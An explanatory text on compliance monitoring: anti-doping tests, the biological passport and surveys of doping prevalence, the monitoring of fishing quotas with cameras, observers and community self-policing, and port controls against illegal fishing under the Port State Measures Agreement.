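The same American survey found that doping did not vary with how risky officials considered a sport. The paper suggests that closer testing and the reporting rules may have offset the greater temptation in high-risk sports. Athletes in closely watched sports may also have been less candid, since the survey relied on them to admit to doping.

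Small doses are harder to catch because an athlete can take them in the evening, and traces of some drugs disappear within hours. Challis (2026), in *UCI President David Lappartient affirms role of night-time testing*, reports that the head of cycling's governing body has defended waking riders for tests, as happened at the Tour de France, despite criticism. Athletes accept this because they cannot compete in major events otherwise, but few companies or governments would agree to anything as intrusive.

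### Stored samples

Anti-doping organisations may keep samples for up to ten years and test them again when laboratories have better methods. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) reports that retests caught 61 weightlifters who had competed at the 2008 or 2012 Olympics, 34 of whom had won medals. It also reports that retests exposed 57% of the 134 violations that changed medal results at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012.

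Because samples are stored, a doper has to evade future tests as well as current ones. But punishment after a retest comes late. A weightlifter caught after eight years may have retired, so a ban has little effect, and the lifter who should have won gets the medal too late for the ceremony and the sponsorship deals. In a survey of 146 elite athletes, respondents considered retesting only moderately effective.

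Westmattelmann and colleagues simulated the trade-off with competitions in which testers check the top three athletes and seven others chosen at random. An ordinary test catches a doped athlete 20% of the time. Retests catch more the longer a sample has been stored, reaching 40% after eight periods. Storing more samples and keeping them longer both reduced doping, but the benefit shrank as storage expanded. The researchers programmed the simulated athletes to respond to the risk of punishment, so the model estimates how much deterrence storage might add but does not test whether real athletes would be deterred.

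### The biological passport

An ordinary test checks for a particular substance, so it can miss a new drug. The athlete biological passport, which WADA introduced in 2009, checks for the effects of doping instead. Testers repeatedly measure the same markers in an athlete's blood or urine and compare each new result with the athlete's earlier ones.

The blood passport is mainly a defence against transfusions and EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Two of its markers are haemoglobin, the protein that carries the oxygen, and reticulocytes, which are young red blood cells. A standard score combines them:

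score = haemoglobin (grams per litre) − 60 × √(reticulocytes as a percentage of red cells)

Suppose an athlete normally has 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1% reticulocytes, which gives a score of 90. After a course of EPO, haemoglobin rises to 165. The body responds to the extra red cells by making fewer new ones, so when the athlete stops taking the drug, reticulocytes fall to 0.25%. The score is now 165 − 30, or 135. The EPO may have left the body, but the combination of many red cells and few young ones is suspicious.

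A haemoglobin level of 165 g/L is normal for many men but stands out in a man whose earlier readings were all near 150. Software calculates each athlete's expected range and narrows it as results accumulate. When a result falls outside the range, experts consider explanations other than doping, such as altitude training, illness or dehydration. An athlete faces a case only if three experts agree that doping is the likely cause.

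Athletes can evade the biological passport by taking doses small enough to keep their test results within their own normal range. The passport is still useful because it limits how much they can take, and a smaller dose generally brings a smaller advantage.

Evidence that the passport reduced doping is thin. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* used blood samples from the world championships in Daegu in 2011 and Moscow in 2013 to estimate the share of endurance athletes who were manipulating their blood. The estimate fell from 18% of 569 athletes to 15% of 653, a difference that could be due to chance. Both championships took place after the passport was introduced, so the comparison cannot show whether doping fell at its introduction. Cycling's federation, which started its programme in 2008, later reported fewer riders with extreme blood values. Riders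 may have stopped doping, or they may have switched to smaller doses.

### How many athletes dope?

In 2024, 0.78% of samples worldwide tested positive, according to a WADA figure cited by the French agency. AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* gives a 2023 rate of 0.80% from 288,865 samples. The rate varies widely between countries. India's agency found 260 positives among 7,113 samples in 2024, or 3.7%, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025).

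These figures measure samples rather than athletes. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (Lauritzen and Solheim, 2024) gives an example in which 20 athletes provide 200 samples and one sample is positive, which is 0.5% of samples but 5% of athletes. Some positives also have an innocent explanation. Between 2013 and 2019, only 0.66% of samples led to a confirmed violation.

Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 world championships in Daegu and Pan-Arab Games in Doha to find out how many were doping. An estimated 43.6% of athletes in Daegu and 57.1% in Doha had doped in the past year. According to the University of Tübingen, only 0.5% of drug tests in Daegu and 3.6% in Doha were positive.

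The survey used randomised response, a method that lets people admit to something without exposing themselves. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered a question about doping. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" referred to.

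The researchers could still work out the total. About a third of athletes get the harmless question, and half of those should say yes. If d is the share of dopers and everyone answers honestly, then

share saying yes = ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × d

If 457 of 1,000 athletes say yes, about 167 of them are answering the birthday question. The other 290 come from the 667 who got the doping question, so d is about 43.5%, close to the Daegu estimate.

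In *Hidden figures* (2022), Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable because many people do not follow the instructions in such surveys. Someone who taps an answer at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 20% of athletes had doped and 30% of all athletes answered at random, the estimate would be 29%. But random answers alone are unlikely to explain the result in Daegu, since nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer that way to turn 20% into 43.6%. Random answers alone could not have pushed the Doha estimate above 50%.

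The critics also had data from a second method used at the same events. Athletes read four harmless statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true half the time, so the average should be at least two. The averages were 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, which would imply a negative doping rate. Petróczi and colleagues concluded that some athletes had chosen a low number to look innocent. After allowing for this, they estimated that 21.2% had doped in Daegu and 10.6% in Doha.

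Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, offered another explanation, that some athletes probably lost track because they had to keep count in their heads. Allowing for both lost counts and deliberate undercounting gives a much higher minimum estimate of doping prevalence from the same data. The Doha survey also asked about dietary supplements, which athletes have little reason to hide.

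| Method | Doping, Daegu | Doping, Doha | Supplements, Doha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Counting, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Counting, Ulrich and colleagues | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% | at least 55.3% |

Other research suggests that about 70% of elite athletes take supplements, so the model's estimate of 8.6% is hard to believe. This casts doubt on its low doping estimates too. The model fits the Daegu answers better than the competing model does, but the competing model fits both sets of Doha answers better. Most other surveys of elite athletes put doping between 0% and 25%, but many covered national or regional events, where doping may be rarer.

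The randomised-response estimates seem closer to the truth for these two events, though they are imprecise. Ulrich and colleagues treat 30% in Daegu and 45% in Doha as minimum doping rates, and they warn that the data are too old to show how common doping is today.

### Is the risk high enough to deter?

The deterrence condition depends on the chance of detection. Dividing the share of positive tests by the share of dopers gives a rough chance that one test catches a doper. This assumes that every positive came from a doper and that testers were no more likely to pick dopers than anyone else. The share of dopers also includes athletes who had doped months earlier and had nothing left to detect, so the estimate probably understates how well tests catch current users. The last column shows the penalty needed to deter doping for the gain of 30 in the payoff table, where the prize was 100.

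| Event | Share who doped | Chance that one test catches a doper | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu | 43.6% | 1.1% | about 2,600 |
| Daegu | 21.2% | 2.4% | about 1,300 |
| Doha | 57.1% | 6.3% | about 480 |
| Doha | 10.6% | 34% | about 90 |

Penalties in sport are limited because a ban takes away only what the athlete would have earned. Suppose a four-year ban means missing 40 contests like the one in the table. In a clean sport, each contest is worth 50 to the athlete, who therefore loses 2,000. If everyone dopes, each is worth only 30, and the athlete loses 1,200. The second Daegu estimate requires a penalty of about 1,300, so the same ban would deter doping in a clean sport but not in one where everyone already dopes. An athlete close to retirement has less to lose in either case.

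More tests would raise the odds of catching a doper. On the two Daegu estimates, ten tests a year would catch about 11% or 21% of dopers if the result of each test were independent of the others. In practice, an athlete who has found a way to pass one test can probably pass the next. Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that sanctions deter athletes only if they believe they have at least a 30% chance of being punished. They also cite a calculation that catching every doper would take 16 to 50 tests per athlete a year.

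Anti-doping enforcement is expensive. Westmattelmann and colleagues put global spending at about $500 million a year, and 48% of a typical organisation's budget goes on testing. With roughly 2,300 positive samples in 2024, testing cost about $100,000 per positive. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is also short of contributions. The United States has withheld $11.4 million in dues since 2023, while the agency's latest budget is $56.3 million, according to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026). A revised code takes effect in January 2027, and more than 60 countries have not finished preparing for it, according to *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (Euronews, 2026).

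Lauritzen and Solheim, who work for Norway's anti-doping agency, favor better-targeted tests over more tests. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of samples rose by 35% but the number of positives rose by only 6%. They suggest using tip-offs, performance data and blood profiles to choose whom to test. They also note that extra testing may have deterred some athletes from doping, which would keep positives down. Given the survey results, deterrence probably doesn't explain most of the low positive rate at the 2011 events.

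Athletes have reasons besides fear of punishment to stay clean. In interviews with athletes caught doping, guilt and shame emerged as stronger deterrents than tests and bans. Tests had failed to deter these athletes, so the finding may not apply to those who never doped.

### Leaving the system: the Enhanced Games

Athletes can also use drugs openly by competing in events that allow them. The Enhanced Games, a commercial competition in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting, permits doping under medical supervision. Its organisers scheduled the first edition for Las Vegas in May 2026 and offered $250,000 to the winner of each event, with $1 million bonuses for certain world records. Athletes who enter reject the norm of restraint publicly, much as a state does by staying outside a treaty.

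The organisers have used the high estimates of doping in their favour. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* notes that their promotional material suggests many athletes already take drugs in secret, but says most athletes under WADA's rules appear to be clean. If athletes believe their rivals dope anyway, they have less reason to stay in a system that forbids it.

World Aquatics, swimming's federation, responded in June 2025 with a rule that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in or supports an event that embraces doping, including coaches, doctors and officials. The company behind the Enhanced Games sued World Aquatics, USA Swimming and WADA for up to $800 million, alleging an illegal boycott. A federal judge in New York dismissed the suit that November.

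The exclusion rule works like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, and it can be enforced without laboratory tests because participants compete in public. It depends on the federation controlling qualification for the Olympics and the world championships. A young swimmer would give up a great deal by leaving, but a retired one has little to lose and may find the prize money attractive.

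Open doping also harms clean athletes less than secret doping does, because athletes who dope openly do not compete with them for the same medals. Clean athletes are still at risk if someone returns to ordinary competition with strength built up on drugs, and exclusion helps to prevent that.

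## Monitoring fishing quotas across many small vessels

Fishing boats work out of sight, and for many of them the crew's own log is the only record of what happened at sea. A quota gives the crew a reason to underreport its catch. Governments check these logs with inspectors, observers, satellites and cameras, all of which suit large boats better than small ones. Some fishing communities manage with little government monitoring because their members watch one another.

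### From a catch limit to one boat's quota

A government usually first sets a total allowable catch for each stock, based on scientists' estimates of how many fish there are. If it then closes the fishery once the fleet reaches that total, every skipper has a reason to catch fish as fast as possible, before the others do. Individual quotas remove the need to race by giving each owner a fixed share of the total. Shares that owners can sell or lease are called individual transferable quotas, or ITQs.

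Suppose the total quota is 1,000 tonnes and an owner holds 1% of it, or 10 tonnes. If the stock recovers and the total rises to 1,500 tonnes, the same share allows 15, so the owner benefits from a healthy stock. But the owner is still tempted to free-ride, because if secretly catching an extra tonne reduces the fleet's future catch by 2 tonnes, the owner's share of that loss is only 20 kilograms.

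New Zealand has managed most of its important fish species with quotas since 1986. A quota share gives its owner an annual catch entitlement, which fishers can trade. Those who catch more than their entitlement pay a fee, called the deemed value, on the excess. The fee is hard to set. If a fish sells for $5 a kilo and the fee is $2, exceeding the entitlement can be profitable. If the fee is $7, the fisher loses money on every extra kilo and may dump it at sea instead. The New Zealand Government's *Feedback sought on catch limits and sustainability* (2026) proposed new fees for 11 stocks.

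### Why cheating pays

A skipper who lands 12 tonnes and reports 10 saves 2 tonnes of quota, but needs a buyer who will falsify the paperwork or pay cash. Landing at night on a quiet jetty keeps the fish out of the buyer's records. Discarding fish at sea needs no accomplice on shore. Suppose large cod sells for $5 a kilo and small cod for $2, while leasing quota costs $3 a kilo. Landing small cod loses $1 a kilo, so the crew is better off throwing it back, often dead. The discarded fish is never counted against the quota, and scientists who rely on landings underestimate how many fish the fleet is killing.

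Holland, Kerr and colleagues (2019), in *Peer Review Report for the Groundfish Plan Development Team Analyses*, assessed a study that compared the financial return from landing and discarding cod, flounder and other bottom-dwelling fish in New England. Landing paid better on average for every stock, but discarding would have paid better on some trips, notably for cod and yellowtail flounder in certain years. The reviewers thought the study understated the problem because its data omitted fish that crews had already discarded.

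King and Sutinen (2010), in *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, put numbers on one boat's decision in the same fishery. Their survey dates from 2007, when the rules there were mostly about closed areas, nets and days at sea, but the calculation is the same for a quota. Fishing illegally raised a mid-sized trawler's expected earnings by $5,500 a trip. The chance of detection was 32.5%, and 33.1% of detected violations led to a penalty. The average penalty was $20,455, which settlements cut to 53% of that amount. The expected penalty was therefore

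0.325 × 0.331 × $20,455 × 0.53 = $1,166

which left the skipper $4,334 better off for breaking the rules.

The authorities could have reversed this result without detecting any more violations. If they had penalised every violation they detected, the expected penalty would have been about $3,520. If they had also collected the penalties in full, it would have been about $6,650, more than the gain. The detection rate is the least certain of these figures. In the Lenfest Ocean Program's *New England Fisheries Enforcement* (2009), a research summary, different groups' average guesses at the national rate range from 24% to 51%. Even at 51%, the expected penalty without these changes would have been only about $1,830.

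King and Sutinen estimate that 12–24% of the harvest was illegal, up from 6–14% in the 1980s. Most of the catch was still legal, although the calculation suggests that every skipper stood to gain by cheating. According to the Lenfest summary, a fairly small number of habitual violators took most of the illegal fish.

### Logbooks, inspectors, satellites and cameras

The table compares the main monitoring methods, using figures from New Zealand where they exist.

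| Method | Cost | Coverage | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logbooks | low, since the crew fills them in | all commercial boats | anything the crew leaves out |
| Dockside checks | staff at each port, or licensed buyers | fish landed at known places | discards, secret landings, dishonest buyers |
| Human observers | wages and a berth for every trip | 39.1% of deepwater fishing effort, 1.3% inshore (2023–24) | trips without an observer |
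| Satellite tracking | a transmitter for each boat and a control centre | boats with a working transmitter | what the boat catches |
| Onboard cameras | about NZ$60,000 per boat a year | 39% of fishing events (late 2025) | footage nobody watches, areas out of view, times when cameras are off |

Dockside checks in New Zealand are easier than checks at sea because the catch passes through relatively few businesses. According to Fisheries New Zealand's *Regulatory Impact Statement Amendments to the Fisheries Act 1996*, the country had 856 registered fishing vessels in 2025 but only 190 licensed fish receivers, the businesses allowed to take their catch. Yet the agency acknowledges that it does little to monitor the receivers, so it has limited means of verifying the weights they report.

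Satellite tracking can alert officials when a boat enters a closed area or stops somewhere unusual on its way home, but it cannot show whether the crew threw fish overboard. Türkiye has recently fitted new transponders to most of its industrial fleet of over 850 vessels, according to Eurofish Magazine's *Ten years of the PSMA in effect* (2026).

Human observers can monitor catches on small vessels, but they are expensive and need sleeping space on board. Fisheries New Zealand's *Observer coverage summary* shows that inshore coverage never exceeded 6.4% of fishing effort in the 12 years to 2023–24. It then fell further as cameras replaced observers.

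*Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024), a government briefing, describes New Zealand's system, in which each boat carries two to four cameras. The footage goes ashore over the mobile phone network, and a computer system matches it to the crew's electronic logbook. Reviewers watch a random selection, weighted towards riskier fishing, and compare it with what the crew reported. The forecast running cost was NZ$15.3 million a year for 255 boats, which gives the average in the table.

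Between October and December 2025, Fisheries New Zealand received footage of 13,839 of the fleet's 35,774 fishing events (each setting and hauling of a net or line). Reviewers watched 3,169, about 9% of all events. That may be enough for boats with cameras, because skippers do not know which hauls will be reviewed. If reviewers watch a random 22% of a boat's hauls and the crew discards fish illegally on ten of them, they have a 92% chance of watching at least one of the ten. They may still miss the offence, and officials may decide not to pursue it. In the programme's first six months, reviewers referred 41 of about 2,100 events for investigation.

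Fishers object to being filmed where they work and sometimes live, and quota owners object to paying for it. Since December 2025, crews have been allowed to switch the cameras off while anchored or drifting, according to the fisheries ministry (MPI, 2025). The government's bill to amend the Fisheries Act would have let boats with cameras or observers return unwanted fish to the sea, provided they counted it against their entitlement. It would also have restricted public access to footage and reduced penalties for exceeding quotas. MacManus (2026), in *Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election*, reports that the minister paused the bill in June 2026 after two governing parties withdrew their support. Recreational fishers had led much of the opposition.

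### What crews report when someone is watching

Fishing crews in New Zealand reported more bycatch and discards once their vessels had cameras. Bolger compared their reports from the first six months with cameras to those from 2018 until the cameras arrived. Reported albatross interactions rose 3.7 times, dolphin captures rose 2.5 times, and the reported volume of discarded fish rose by 30%. Trawler crews reported discarding 12.8 times as much undersized snapper.

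Later figures vary. RNZ (2024) reported a sevenfold increase in dolphin captures and a 46% increase in discards by April 2024. A year later, an official told the Otago Daily Times that reported dolphin interactions were 6.1 times the earlier level (*Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*). Dolphin captures are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the ratio a great deal. *The value add of cameras*, an article by the industry body Seafood New Zealand, makes the same point about a 950% increase that involved very few fish. A statistical study of longline boats published by Fisheries New Zealand found a smaller effect, in which crews with cameras reported seabird captures at 1.6 to 2.2 times the previous rate.

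Better evidence comes from Australia, where officials had already been checking one part of the catch. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) covers 28 tuna and billfish boats that fished every year from 2009 to 2016. The boats got cameras in mid-2015, and reviewers aimed to check 10% of each boat's hauls.

| Logbook reports per 1,000 hooks | Six years before cameras | First two years with cameras |
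|---|---|---|
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species discarded | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Turtle interactions | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabird interactions | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |

After cameras were installed, reports of fish that the boats kept barely changed, because officials had always checked those fish on landing. Reports of discarded fish doubled, and reports of seabirds rose ninefold. The study had no comparison group of boats without cameras, so changes in the sea could explain part of the increase. But such changes are unlikely to have affected mainly the catches that nobody had been checking, and crews with cameras are unlikely to have started catching more seabirds. By late 2025, New Zealand crews were reporting 93% of the protected-species captures that reviewers found in the footage.

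Observers have a similar effect, but only while they are aboard. Holland and colleagues reviewed several analyses from New England and concluded that crews behave differently with an observer. For example, trips without one were shorter, and the catches differed. Managers use observed trips to estimate discards on all the others, so these differences can distort their estimates. Suppose observers join 20 of 100 trips and record 50 kilograms of discards on each. Managers would estimate 5,000 kilograms for the fleet. If crews discard 150 kilograms on each unobserved trip, the true total is 13,000. Since 2010, coverage targets in this fishery have ranged from 14% to 40% of trips, according to *Why We Need Monitoring on All New England Groundfish Trips* by the Conservation Law Foundation, a campaign group.

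### Do individual quotas prevent collapse?

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello and two colleagues, 2008) examined catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had individual transferable quotas. The study counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch to date. About 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, but the proportion among quota fisheries was roughly half that of the rest.

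Governments may have introduced quotas mainly where fish stocks were already healthier, so the researchers matched quota fisheries with similar fisheries without quotas by ecosystem, genus or species, and also compared fisheries with their own earlier records. In the matched comparisons, quota fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in collapse. Each further year under quotas reduced the risk by another 0.4 to 0.5 points, roughly cancelling the yearly increase of 0.54 points in fisheries without quotas. The researchers calculated that only 9% of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all of them had adopted quotas in 1970.

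Catch is a poor measure of how many fish are in the sea. A fishery can look collapsed because the government has nearly closed it to let it recover, while a fleet can keep its catch up for years as the stock shrinks. The researchers used catch because no global database of fish abundance existed, and argued that overcounting collapses made their test conservative. Matching also cannot rule out that countries with quotas had better fisheries agencies. Many of the quota fisheries were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia.

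Studies with better data found smaller benefits. In *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, Essington (2010) examined 15 quota programmes and found that discard rates fell and catches became steadier, but fish stocks were no larger on average. In *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) stood by the original result but acknowledged that later work had both supported and challenged it.

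*Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (Melnychuk et al., 2012) compared 345 stocks. It found overfishing in 9% of stocks with individual quotas, 13% of stocks with only a fleet-wide limit, and 41% of stocks where governments restricted effort, such as days at sea. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from having an overall catch limit. Dividing that limit into individual quotas helps fleets keep to it, but the study found no evidence that doing so increased the number of fish.

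Even a well-run quota system can't guarantee that a fish stock will recover. New Zealand cut its catch limits for tarakihi, a popular food fish, in 2018, 2019 and 2022. The stock has not recovered as the government hoped, probably in part because warmer water has affected the number of young fish.

### Why very small boats defeat central monitoring

Monitoring costs depend more on the number of boats than on the amount of fish caught. If a camera system costs $60,000 a year, it adds 60 cents a kilo on a boat that lands 100 tonnes a year. On a boat that lands 5 tonnes, it adds $12 a kilo, which is more than many fish are worth. A simpler system would be cheaper, but someone would still have to install it, repair it and watch the footage.

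The smallest boats may also have no dry space for the equipment and no independent power supply. New Zealand exempted boats under 8 metres that use set nets (nets left standing in the water), and officials later proposed exempting all boats of that size. Observers do not fit on such boats either. Dockside checks are difficult because a small boat can land on any beach, and its owner can sell the catch to neighbours or a restaurant. Each boat takes little, so an inspector who spends a day catching one offender protects few fish, even though hundreds of small boats together can deplete a bay.

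### Communities that police themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. The community knew who was entitled to use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and users had a say in changing them. The people who checked compliance were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and rose for repeated or serious offences. Members had a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government accepted their right to organise. Larger systems had several layers of organisation.

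One of Ostrom's examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers, most of them in boats with a crew of two or three, had been fighting over the best places. In the 1970s they agreed to rotate among the fishing sites. Each September they listed the eligible fishers and the sites, which were spaced far enough apart that nets at one would not block the fish from the next. They drew lots for starting places. Every day until January each boat moved one site east, and after that one site west, so everyone got a turn at the good sites.

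Alanya's rules limited where people fished rather than how much they caught, which made cheating easy to see. A fisher who took a good site out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was. That person had good reason to object, so monitoring took almost no effort or money, and the community did not have to persuade anyone to do it. Fishers would have found it much harder to check each other's compliance with a quota on weight.

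Small penalties can also be enough when observation is close. If neighbours notice 80% of violations and always act on them, a penalty just above 125 deters a gain of 100. The New England trawler had only about an 11% chance of being penalised, so deterring it would have taken a penalty of more than $51,000. A mild first penalty also allows for honest mistakes and hardship, while showing the offender that others are watching.

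Surveys suggest that fishers comply more readily with rules they consider fair. King and Sutinen argue that moral obligation and peer pressure often keep fishers honest when cheating would be profitable. They found these influences weak in New England, where many fishers considered the targets for rebuilding stocks arbitrary and unfair. Many also expected illegal fishing by others to deprive them of any benefit from the recovery, which weakened these influences further. The surveys can't show that perceived unfairness causes violations, because people who break a rule may call it unfair to excuse themselves. Still, King and Sutinen conclude, much as Ostrom does, that authorities should reserve severe penalties for habitual violators. Treating occasional offenders as harshly could make the whole system seem unjust.

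Self-policing has worked less well where users have little in common or cannot keep others out. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, Ostrom found trawlers, small boats, spear fishers and charter operators competing for the same fish without effective shared rules. Larger groups have more trouble recognising strangers and agreeing on penalties. A community may also enforce its rules faithfully and still overfish if the rules protect members' incomes at the expense of people elsewhere.

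Migration further weakens the incentive for restraint. If a village takes 2% of the catch from a stock that swims past many coasts, it gets only about 2% of the benefit of its own restraint. Villagers can shame a neighbour at the harbour, but they can't do the same to the crew of a foreign-flagged trawler that fishes offshore and sells its catch in another country's port.

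## Closing ports and markets to illegal fishing

Villagers have little power over the crew of a foreign trawler. On the high seas, usually only the state that registered a ship can punish its crew, and some states hardly try. Other governments can put pressure on the ship's owner by closing their ports to the ship or refusing to import its fish. More than 100 countries now apply a treaty on port controls. It has made unregulated ports harder to reach, but the evidence does not yet show how much illegal fishing it has prevented.

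### Choosing a flag

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a ship the nationality of the state whose flag it flies. On the high seas, that state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, except where treaties provide otherwise. The Convention calls for a "genuine link" between ship and state, but lets each state set its own conditions for registration.

This freedom makes flags of convenience possible. Owners who use them avoid close checks and save on tax, insurance, safety and labour, as Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila explain in *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (2026). They can also escape catch limits, because a regional fisheries organisation's rules bind only the states that have accepted them. The flag state also has a reason to free-ride, because it collects fees while the damage falls on everyone who fishes the stock. Most flags of convenience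 belong to developing countries, but companies from developed countries usually own and run the ships, according to Agnew and colleagues in *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (2009).

Owners can also change flags. The Convention forbids a change during a voyage or a port call unless the ship really changes owner or registry. But Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources* notes that a ship can change registers without entering a port in either country. Dialogue Earth reports that 28% of the support vessels that carry away catches or supply fuel had changed flags within ten years. Panama was the most active flag state. Changing flags is lawful, and many owners do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

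A flag can also hide foreign owners. Ghana banned foreign ownership of trawlers that fly its flag, yet Chinese companies control many of them through local front companies. Le Billon and colleagues estimate that this costs Ghana $14.4–23.7 million a year in lost licence fees and penalties.

### Estimates of illegal and untracked fishing

Le Billon and colleagues estimate that 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes of illicit fish, worth $6.2–12.2 billion, entered trade each year from 2015 to 2019. This was 8–15% of the world's marine catch. Industrial fleets accounted for 82–93% of the illicit fish, and about half of the value came from fishing grounds off West Africa and East Asia.

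An earlier estimate for 2000–2003 put illegal and unreported fishing at 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, with a central figure of 18% of the catch. The common claim that one in five wild fish is caught illegally comes from this estimate, so it describes fishing more than 20 years ago. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap between them does not prove a decline. Researchers do think unreported catches have fallen since the mid-1990s. Le Billon and colleagues note that this could mean less illegal fishing, or more owners passing off illegal fish as legal.

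Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio beacon that broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. Radar satellites can detect ships even when their beacons are off. A radar survey that Le Billon and colleagues cite found at least 28,800 fishing vessels longer than 15 metres at sea at any one time in 2017–2021. About three quarters of them, some 21,600, were not publicly visible through their beacons.

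An untracked ship may be operating legally, since not every country requires AIS, some crews turn it off for fear of pirates, and some ships report their position privately to their own government. Park, Van Osdel and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet*, tried to measure legality more directly by matching the identities of about 35,000 vessels with ten years of position data. They found that potentially unauthorised or internationally unregulated vessels did about 17% of fishing on the high seas. Their data could not cover ships that never broadcast a position.

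### One catch from the high seas to the shop

Suppose a fishing vessel with a flag of convenience takes 100 tonnes of tuna on the high seas without the required permission. It meets a refrigerated cargo ship (a reefer) that already holds 900 tonnes of legal tuna. The fishing crew transfers its catch to the reefer, takes on fuel and goes back to fishing. The reefer unloads all 1,000 tonnes at a port where officials ask few questions. A processing plant packs the fish, a container ship takes it abroad, and a supermarket sells it.

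| Stage | Who could stop the catch | How it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | the flag state | the flag state does not check |
| Transfer at sea | the flag states of both ships, or an observer on board | the crews mix it with legal fish |
| Landing | the port state | the reefer picks a lax port |
| Processing and shipping | food and customs inspectors | sealed containers, false labels |
| Import | the buyer's government, or the retailer | forged or misleading catch documents |

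Transfers at sea let a fishing vessel avoid port inspections for months or years. They also make a clean inspection less informative. Le Billon and colleagues cite research showing that suspect vessels are more likely to visit strict ports after meeting a refrigerated cargo ship, presumably because they have already offloaded the suspicious catch. Even in the western and central Pacific, whose $22 billion tuna fishery is among the most closely regulated in the world, the vast majority of transfers could not be confirmed from public data.

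Port controls have an advantage over patrols because there are fewer ports than vessels to watch. The world has about 64,000 fishing vessels longer than 24 metres, and nearly all their fish has to pass through a port. The port is also often the last place where officials can clearly link fish to the vessel that caught it, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study finds global treaty curbing illegal fishing*. After that, illegal fish look the same as legal fish.

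Fines alone have not made illegal fishing unprofitable. Sumaila and others calculated in 2006 that fines would have to rise 24-fold to do so, even if the authorities detected 20% of offences. At a detection rate of 5–10%, which Le Billon and colleagues consider more realistic, fines would have to be 74 to 173 times higher. An owner who faces a large fine can also rename the ship, change its flag or hide behind a chain of companies. Closing ports to the ship costs its owner money even without a court case.

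### The Port State Measures Agreement

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) brokered the Port State Measures Agreement, which took effect in 2016. It was the first binding treaty aimed specifically at illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. "Unregulated" fishing includes, for example, a ship fishing a managed stock under the flag of a state outside the organisation that manages it.

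The treaty applies to foreign ships, including refrigerated cargo ships and supply vessels. Each party names the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use. A captain must request entry in advance and supply a standard set of information early enough for officials to check it. If officials have sufficient proof of illegal fishing, they must refuse entry or let the ship in only to inspect it and take action at least as effective as refusal. A ship's presence on a regional organisation's blacklist can be sufficient proof. A ship in distress may always enter.

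Even after a ship has entered port, officials must not let it unload, transfer fish, refuel or undergo repairs if it lacks a valid licence or if they have reasonable grounds to suspect illegal fishing. They must also refuse if they ask the flag state to confirm that the catch complied with regional rules and it doesn't do so within a reasonable time. This makes a flag of convenience less useful, because an unresponsive flag state can leave the owner with nowhere to land the catch.

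The inspecting country must send its results to the flag state and, where relevant, to other governments and fisheries organisations. Without this exchange, a ship that one port has turned away could gain entry to the next.

FAO's *Results of the 2024 questionnaire* (2025) shows how 61 parties, or 77% of the total, say they apply these rules. They required an average of 59 hours' notice, but some required none. The average inspection rate for foreign ships entering designated ports was 49%, ranging from 12% in Europe to 93% in the south-west Pacific. Together, respondents reported 22,198 inspections a year, though comparatively high numbers from Europe skew that total.

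Refusals were much rarer. Most respondents (83%) had measures for refusing entry to a ship on proof of illegal fishing, but only 24% of those, or about one in five of all respondents, had ever used them. 18% had denied a ship the use of the port after an inspection gave clear grounds for suspicion. Refusals may be rare because ships with illegal fish avoid these ports, which would be a good sign, or because officials rarely look hard. The questionnaire responses are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

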